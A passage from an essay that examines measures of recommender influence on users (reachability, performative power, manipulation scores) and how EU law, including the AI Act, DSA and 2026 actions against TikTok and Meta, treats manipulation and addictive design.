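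Such an audit can avoid wrongly blaming a recommender for a narrow feed. Akpinar and colleagues give the example of someone whose feed is narrow but matches their taste, because they watch only dog videos even when the app suggests others. Sharma, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*, add a distinction between the effects of a user's past and future choices. They argue that a narrow feed doesn't violate the user's agency if rating cat videos badly last year would have made it more varied today, but does if the user now turns to dog videos and the feed still shows only cats.

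The conclusion about the past is premature. An audit might show that Ines would still get cooking videos if she had kept clicking on them, but it wouldn't show why she stopped. The app may have been the reason.

Reachability is the best-developed measure of this kind. In *Recommendations and User Agency*, Dean, Rich and Recht (2019) call an item reachable if some permitted change to a user's ratings would lead the system to recommend it. The amount of recourse a user has is the percentage of unseen items they can reach. The difficulty of recourse is the average amount they would have to change their ratings to reach each of those items.

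Some items may be out of reach for everyone. Suppose an app describes each video by two numbers, for cooking and running, and shows each user the unseen video with the highest predicted value. A cooking video is (1, 0), a running video is (0, 1), and a video about what marathon runners eat is (0.4, 0.4). The app would predict values of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4 for someone with tastes of (0.5, 0.5), and 0.8, 0.2 and 0.4 for someone with tastes of (0.8, 0.2). As long as tastes can't be negative and unseen videos of the first two kinds remain, no set of tastes puts the marathon video first. Dean and colleagues found the general geometric condition for this. They also proved a result for the case where every item is available to someone. If the items a user has rated are different enough and ratings can take any value, the user can reach every item by changing about as many ratings as the model has dimensions.

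Dean and colleagues considered a single round of recommendations. Sharma and colleagues extended reachability to several rounds, using

max P(the system recommends item j after k rounds),

where the maximum is over all the ways the user could rate what they see along the way. They also measured stability, which is how little one user's recommendations change when another user changes their ratings. In tests on about a million film ratings, users could reach more when they had five rounds instead of one, but other people could also disturb their recommendations more. A standard method called matrix factorisation gave users more reach than a recurrent neural network, but less stability. A system that responds readily to Ines may therefore respond readily to strangers too, and both affect her control over her feed.

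The maximum in the formula describes what a user could do if they knew which ratings to give. Suppose five carefully chosen ratings would raise a user's chance of seeing a string quartet from 1% to 60%, while five ordinary ones would raise it to 2%. The app would score 60%, although almost nobody would find those five ratings. Akpinar and colleagues suggest that auditors could average over possible changes instead of taking the best one. The average would be closer to most people's experience, especially since users rarely use the controls they have.

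### How far can a platform move people?

Reachability measures how much users can change what the recommender shows. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, measure influence in the other direction. A platform's performative power is

P = sup_f (1/N) Σᵤ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))],

where N is the number of users, z(u) is some fact about user u now, z_f(u) is what it would be if the platform took action f, and dist is the distance between the two. The formula averages this distance over users and then takes the highest average the platform could achieve with any available action.

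Suppose three people watch 10, 20 and 30 minutes of extreme political videos a day. Under one new ranking they would watch 20, 20 and 50 minutes, an average change of 10 minutes. Under another they would watch 5, 15 and 25 minutes, an average change of 5 minutes. If these are the only rankings the company could adopt, its power over this kind of viewing is 10 minutes, the larger of the two average changes.

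Any experiment that tests one of a platform's available actions gives a minimum estimate of its power. Gauthier and colleagues found that switching on X's algorithm shifted political opinions by an average of 0.12 standard deviations. This is a minimum estimate of X's power over political opinions because the average distance that individuals moved can't be smaller than the average shift. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a later overview, notes that the measure can be used both to judge what a platform could do and to quantify what it has done.

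In a simple theoretical model, Hardt and colleagues found that a monopoly has the most power when it can personalise its decisions, and that competition reduces this power, which can fall to zero when two firms offer perfect substitutes. They also proved that a firm with little power can do little better than fit its predictions to people as they are, while a powerful firm may gain by steering them. The measure therefore helps show where firms could have an incentive to manipulate people.

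A high performative power score doesn't show whether the company has used that power, or for what purpose. A language app that could double the time people spend practising would score highly, and its users might be delighted. If z is viewing time, a high score also needn't mean that anyone's preferences would change.

### Scores for manipulation and for feeling free

A proposed benchmark is meant to measure manipulation. Its designers calculate users' initial preferences, collect training data, train several recommenders and let them interact with users. They then compute a "Manipulation Score" and a "Preference Shift". In tests on synthetic and real-world data, a higher click rate didn't necessarily mean a better estimate of what users had initially preferred. It could come from prompting people to choose more items they had not favoured at first. The training data strongly affected the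 results, particularly for the more powerful algorithms.

Like other measures of how much tastes change, these scores could count against a service for introducing someone to fado music. Carroll and colleagues object to treating every significant change in preference as manipulation.

*Hidden Intentions Behind Recommender Systems*, a master's thesis (Mondragón Briseño, 2024), separates the size of a preference change from its secrecy. In a simulated book service, users' preferences shifted by 9.79% when the recommender secretly prioritised certain books, by 4.01% when users knew about the priority, and by 2.58% when no books had priority. Social influence reduced the 4.01% shift to 3.64%. This comparison is a good design for an experiment on real people, but in a simulation the result depends on how the modeller assumes people react to being told.

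Psychologists measure autonomy with questionnaires. Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory treats autonomy as a basic psychological need, and researchers who use the theory ask people how strongly they agree that they feel free to choose what they do, or that they feel pressured. Dorian Peters, Rafael Calvo and Ryan adapted such questionnaires for technology use. A researcher could give one to people with different feeds and compare their answers.

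These scales can detect pressure that people notice, such as an app that ends a 200-day streak if they take an evening off. They are poor at detecting hidden influence, because someone who doesn't know about it has no reason to feel less free. Telling people about it before they answer may bias their answers. Carroll and colleagues warn that just asking someone whether a system changed their behaviour may make them more likely to say yes.

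### Wrongs without a measure

SHAPE stands for secrecy, harm, agency, privacy and exogeneity (serving interests other than those of the person influenced). Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues don't claim that the list is complete or that its categories never overlap. Comparing SHAPE with the available measures shows where those measures have gaps.

| Why the influence may be wrong | Closest measure | What the measure misses |
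|---|---|---|
| Secrecy about intent or means | Comparison of secret and open influence | What real users know about their own feeds |
| Harm | Money values and reported well-being | Harm that people don't notice |
| Fewer options | Reachability | Whether users can find the way |
| Added costs | Difficulty of recourse, Barrier-to-Exit | Who or what caused the delay |
| No consent | None | – |
| Bypassed reasoning | None | – |
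| Influence that is hard to resist | Use beyond what people planned | Influence that changes the plans |
| Misuse of private information, or mass surveillance | None for its part in influence | – |
| Serving someone else's interests | None | – |
| Power over people | Performative power | How the company uses its power |

Some of the gaps look easier to fill. Suppose two films suit a viewer equally well, and a streaming service always recommends the one that costs it less. The viewer loses nothing and can still reach both films, so none of the scores would change, but the service has put its own interests first. A company could detect this by running its recommender once with its own goals and once with goals the user had chosen, then counting the recommendations that differ.

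Bypassed reasoning is harder to measure. Researchers could give a random half of users more information and a minute to think before each choice, then compare their choices with those of the other half. That might work for news or political videos, but they would learn little about music, since few people love a song for reasons that a minute's thought could improve.

### Control over a feed and control over a life

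Someone could score highly on control and still not govern themselves. After his conversion, Bob may be able to clear his feed of conspiracy videos with two taps, but he uses the same control to ask for more. Conversely, a woman who listens every evening to a radio presenter she trusts can't change the songs, but she chose the arrangement and could give good reasons for it. Reachability would be perfect for Bob and zero for her, although she seems more autonomous.

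A defender of these measures can reply that control is observable. Dean and colleagues study what is possible for users rather than predict what they will do, because such predictions are only as good as the model of human behaviour behind them. An auditor can change a set of ratings and record what the system recommends, without deciding which of Bob's outlooks is really his. Control also matters under most accounts of autonomy, because if Bob tires of the videos, he will need a way to stop the system recommending them.

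This is a good reason to measure control, but a low score is more informative than a high one. If people try to leave a topic and their feeds keep returning them to it, something is probably wrong. Being able to leave easily is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong, because the people whom the recommender has changed most may be the least likely to try. A company could also raise its score by adding a setting that few people find.

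Researchers could study Christman's question about whether people would have resisted by telling users how their apps had chosen for them, as in the example of the opera and outrage viewers. They could show a random half of users a plain history of how their feeds had changed and why, give everyone a button that restored the mix of a year earlier, and compare how many in each half pressed it. Even if few of the informed users pressed it, the researchers couldn't be sure that the users' tastes were their own. Bob might read his history, conclude that the app had helped him discover the truth, and leave the button alone.

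## When does the law count influence on users as harm?

If Bob reads his history and leaves the button alone, he is unlikely to complain, but a regulator may still have to decide whether his app broke the law. In the European Union, the AI Act bans some kinds of manipulation, and the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create.

### The ban on manipulative techniques

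Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, which INNOQ reproduces online, prohibits certain AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The techniques must distort people's behaviour, or be intended to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. They must also lead people to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. All of these conditions must be met, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

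Suppose a regulator investigates the video app that led a man from local news to clips of people shouting at officials. The engineers trained it only to increase viewing time, but that alone would not protect the company. The ban applies even without an intention to manipulate, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The regulator would still have to identify a manipulative technique. The man saw every clip, so nothing was subliminal in the ordinary sense, and the app told him nothing false.

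The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, allow "lawful persuasion". According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a system probably qualifies if it operates transparently, facilitates free and informed consent, and complies with other relevant laws. The man's app doesn't clearly qualify, because he doesn't know that it keeps choosing clips that make him angry.

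A broader definition of "subliminal" would make it easier to establish that a system uses a subliminal technique. In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) favoured a definition that covers attempts to influence people who are likely to remain unaware of the attempt, how it works, or its effects on their decisions, values or beliefs. Nearly every recommender would meet this definition, including the one that played the fado, because few people know how their feeds work. The definition therefore comes with a further test of whether the technique significantly reduces people's capacity to act on their own values. To apply this test, a court would have to decide which values are a person's own, and philosophers disagree about that.

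The condition about informed decisions fits a misleading sales page better than a change in taste. When the man opens another clip, he knows roughly what it contains and chooses it because he enjoys such clips. The app may have changed what he wants without weakening his ability to choose. Franklin and colleagues would require an informed decision to involve comprehension, accurate information, freedom from manipulation and an understanding of the AI system's influence. By that standard the man is not fully informed, because he doesn't understand how the app influenced how he spends his evenings.

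The regulator would also need a baseline for what the user would otherwise have decided. Suppose he has a 90% chance of watching outrage clips tonight, to use invented figures. Without tonight's recommendations the chance would be 85%, because he would probably search for the clips himself. Without the past year's recommendations it would be 20%. Tonight's feed therefore adds 5 percentage points, and the year's recommendations add 70. Article 5 doesn't specify how far back the baseline should go, and the year's effect is much harder to estimate.

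Even if the regulator succeeded on all these points, it would need evidence of significant harm. The Act's preamble mentions serious effects on health and financial interests. If the man now sleeps badly and has fallen behind at work, the regulator has some evidence of such harm, but it probably has none if he has only come to love quarrels. This requirement rightly protects the streaming service that led a user to love fado, but it also excludes the person who gradually lost all interest in local news and doesn't miss it.

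Article 5(1)(b) separately bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Inside Privacy reports that the guidelines give the example of systems that use personalised, unpredictable rewards to encourage excessive play. This example is closer to what critics of recommenders describe, but its concern is compulsion. An ordinary adult who has developed a taste for outrage also would not be in any of the protected groups.

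### Should the ban cover preferences?

Some researchers saw these gaps while the law was still in draft. The first version of the ban covered only physical or psychological harm, as quoted in Franklin and colleagues' call for a science of preference change. *Missing Mechanisms of Manipulation in the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) argued that lawmakers should also consider preference change, harm to people's time, and harm to their right to an unmanipulated opinion. The final article refers to "significant harm" without limiting it to physical or psychological harm. A large loss of time might therefore count, but a changed opinion with no further consequences would be hard to include.

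In 2023, Franklin and colleagues objected that the European Parliament's amended draft protected only behaviour. They argued that a system could distort someone's preferences now and lead to harmful behaviour only much later. They proposed that the Act also ban systems that purposefully and materially manipulate or distort preferences. The final ban still refers only to behaviour.

The objection is partly right about delayed harm. Suppose an app gives someone a taste for gambling in January and they lose their savings in November. The loss comes from their behaviour, and the ban sets no time limit on when the harm must occur. A regulator could act before November if the loss was reasonably likely. The delay matters mainly because it makes causes harder to separate. By November the person may also have moved in with a friend who gambles, or lost a job and hoped to win back the rent.

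The objection is stronger when no harmful behaviour follows, as with the lost interest in local news. But a ban on distorting preferences would need a standard for undistorted preferences. Franklin and colleagues again define preferences so broadly that they include almost anything a recommender could affect. Their requirement that the distortion be purposeful would exempt a service that changed tastes by accident, but it might not exempt one that deliberately taught people to enjoy opera, unless the court had already decided that this isn't distortion.

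### Making the platform assess the risk

The DSA avoids several of these problems because the Commission doesn't have to show that a particular user was manipulated. Article 34 requires very large platforms to assess the systemic risks that their services create, including the part their recommenders play, and Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks. The risks listed in Article 34 include serious harm to physical and mental well-being and negative effects on civic discourse and elections. A large shift in political opinions could conceivably count as an effect on civic discourse or elections, but no item on the list is about tastes as such.

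These platforms must also offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling, the automated analysis of personal data to predict things such as a person's interests. They don't have to make this version the default. Switching to it may also do little for established users, whose opinions hardly changed in the experiment on X when they switched to a chronological feed.

The result of a platform's own risk assessment depends on what the platform measures. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, examined TikTok's 2025 report, in which the company acknowledges that repeated viewing of similar videos may affect well-being even when every video is within the rules. TikTok rated all "online engagement risks" together, as medium-high in severity and likely to occur, and considered the remaining risk medium after its safeguards. The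 medium rating drew on figures for removing videos that broke the rules. Isola objects that those figures can't show whether someone is still getting a fifth permitted video on the same sad theme. TikTok also measured its user controls by how many people adopted them, not by their effect.

### Enforcement in 2026

The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), published on 6 February, lists infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and a highly personalised recommender among the app's addictive features. The Commission argued that constant new content puts users into "autopilot mode", which may lead to compulsive behaviour and weaken self-control. It said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how often people open the app and how long minors spend on it at night. It also said TikTok's time limits were too easy to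 dismiss and its parental controls took time and skill to set up.

The Commission wanted TikTok to adapt its recommender, disable infinite scroll over time and introduce effective breaks, including at night. The breaks would need testing, because night use rose when a Chinese platform promoted clips telling people to go to bed. A break that stops the feed might work better than another video in it.

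TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026). The same month, the Commission opened formal proceedings against the shopping platform Shein over features such as points that reward activity (DSA Observatory, *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under DSA*, 2026). In July it preliminarily concluded that Instagram and Facebook also broke the law through addictive design. Meta must change key features or risk a fine that could reach billions of euros (NL Times, *Addictive design*, 2026).

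A finding on 6 November came closest to addressing preference change. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a loop much like the one Jiang and colleagues modelled, in which the feed recommends more of a type of content the more someone interacts with it. But the harm in question is to mental health, from repeated videos about subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission doesn't have to show that anyone came to like these videos, because someone could keep watching them with the same tastes and still become more miserable.

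*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials deliberately studied videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules. They analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and design experts, and obtained internal documents and data. They concluded that TikTok's attempts to vary the feed were ineffective, that refreshing it helped only briefly, and that the "not interested" button stopped working after a while. They kept their testing methods secret so that platforms couldn't game them. The secrecy is understandable, but it prevents outside researchers from checking how well the tests separate the recommender's influence from the user's own choices.

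The Commission wants TikTok to base recommendations on what users say they want, instead of on signals such as viewing time. This would help the student with the guilty pleasure if TikTok asked her about it, but it would not help Bob.

TikTok rejected the November findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). The findings against TikTok and Meta are all preliminary. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

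In the United States, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for addictive design in March 2026, according to an opinion column in the Miami Herald. A product can be addictive without changing what someone likes, so this liability doesn't by itself establish that a changed preference is an injury. TikTok has reached a settlement in Alabama, but Martin reports that Commission officials consider their own case a deeper examination of the recommender.

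### Two proposals for new rules

The Commission has also proposed two new laws, the KIDS Act in September 2026 and the Digital Fairness Act in November. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) point out in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that these are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

The KIDS Act would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children. Officials told Martin that the TikTok investigation directly inspired this rule. A recommender that gave 99% of the weight to predicted engagement and 1% to a survey answer would not rely "solely" on engagement, but its feed would look almost the same as one based on engagement alone. Existing DSA guidelines on minors go further, but they only advise platforms to put children's explicit signals ahead of their behaviour, according to Osborne Clarke's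 *Digital Regulation*.

The Digital Fairness Act would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the ban would apply to every trader with an online interface, and Parliament and the Council had yet to take positions when the Commission published the text. Economic behaviour here includes more than spending money. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the proposal treats continuing to use a service as a transactional decision, so a company could break the rules by manipulating someone into watching free videos for another hour.

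This still tests decisions, not the tastes behind them. Manipulative designs may change preferences gradually as well as prompt an immediate purchase, according to an article in The Regulatory Review, which also reports the legal scholar Leiser's concern that existing EU laws may miss the more deeply embedded designs. The new proposal would also require controls that let users switch off features such as autoplay and infinite scroll. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026), Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, argues that the proposal leaves too much responsibility with users. The trials of feed controls support this, since people who received no prompts hardly ever adjusted their feeds.

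The Commission's impact assessment estimates that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion a year in losses to consumers, or about €30 per person in the EU, including the value of lost time. This figure covers everything from subscriptions to influencer marketing, so it can't be used as a value for the effects of recommenders. Valuing lost time also requires deciding which hours were lost, and the outrage viewer may have changed his mind about that as his tastes changed.

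### Harm, baseline and proof

The EU rules differ in what an authority has to compare and prove.

| | Harm that counts | Comparison | What the authority must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, manipulation ban | Significant harm | The decision the person would otherwise have taken | Every condition of the ban |
| DSA, risk duties | Systemic risks; in the TikTok design cases, harm to well-being | A service with adequate safeguards | That the platform assessed or reduced the risk inadequately |
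| Digital Fairness Act, proposed interface ban | Deceived or manipulated consumers, or distorted economic behaviour | An interface without the deceptive or manipulative design | That the design is likely to have this effect |

Under both the AI Act's ban and the Commission's findings against TikTok, a changed preference matters only if it leads to further harm, such as illness, compulsion or financial loss. Regulators therefore don't have to choose between a person's old and new tastes, and they can leave welcome changes alone. But a company could greatly narrow what people care about without breaking these rules, as long as no such harm followed.

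The DSA's approach is easier to enforce because the platform has to investigate its own effects and already holds the data. According to an internal TikTok review that Bloomberg reported and Martin describes, the company made changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects but withheld them from a control group of about 10% of its users. The group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who killed himself in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. If TikTok chose the group at random, it has been able to compare people who got the more repetitive feed with similar people who got the changes, which outside researchers cannot do.
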